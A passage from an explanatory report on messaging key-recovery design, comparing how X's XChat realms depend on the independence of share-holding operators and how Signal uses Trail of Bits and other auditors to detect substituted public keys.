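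X says it plans to let users choose realms that other organisations operate, but gives no date. It released its chat service as a separate app in April 2026 and withdrew the app in September. Hall (2026), in *XChat, X’s standalone messaging app, currently unavailable on App Store*, reports that X itself removed the app and that Apple did not force it to. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *XChat disappears from app stores*, X is moving more functions into its main app. The chat service is still available there, so its users still depend on X's realms.

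The weakness here is a lack of independence, as when two companies tied to World held the shares of its iris data. Organisations that the service does not control must therefore hold enough of the shares. The user's app must also be able to verify each organisation's server for itself, or the service could replace that server with a fake one.

This would make X's system less reliable and less convenient to run. If two of three outside operators went offline, nobody could recover a key, and X's engineers could not fix the problem themselves. X would also need the operators' cooperation for every update. The operators would want payment, which would give X some influence over them.

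Separate organisations may still share a weakness if they all run the same software. Signal, a rival messaging service, has done more than X to avoid this, although for a different problem. Someone who starts a Signal chat gets the other person's public key from Signal's server, and a hacked server could supply an attacker's key instead. *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* (Hess, 2026) describes a new system with three auditors that help detect such substitutions. Trail of Bits operates one of them and wrote its software from scratch. A bug in Signal's code is therefore less likely to affect that auditor, but Trail of Bits has to maintain a second program that does much the same job.
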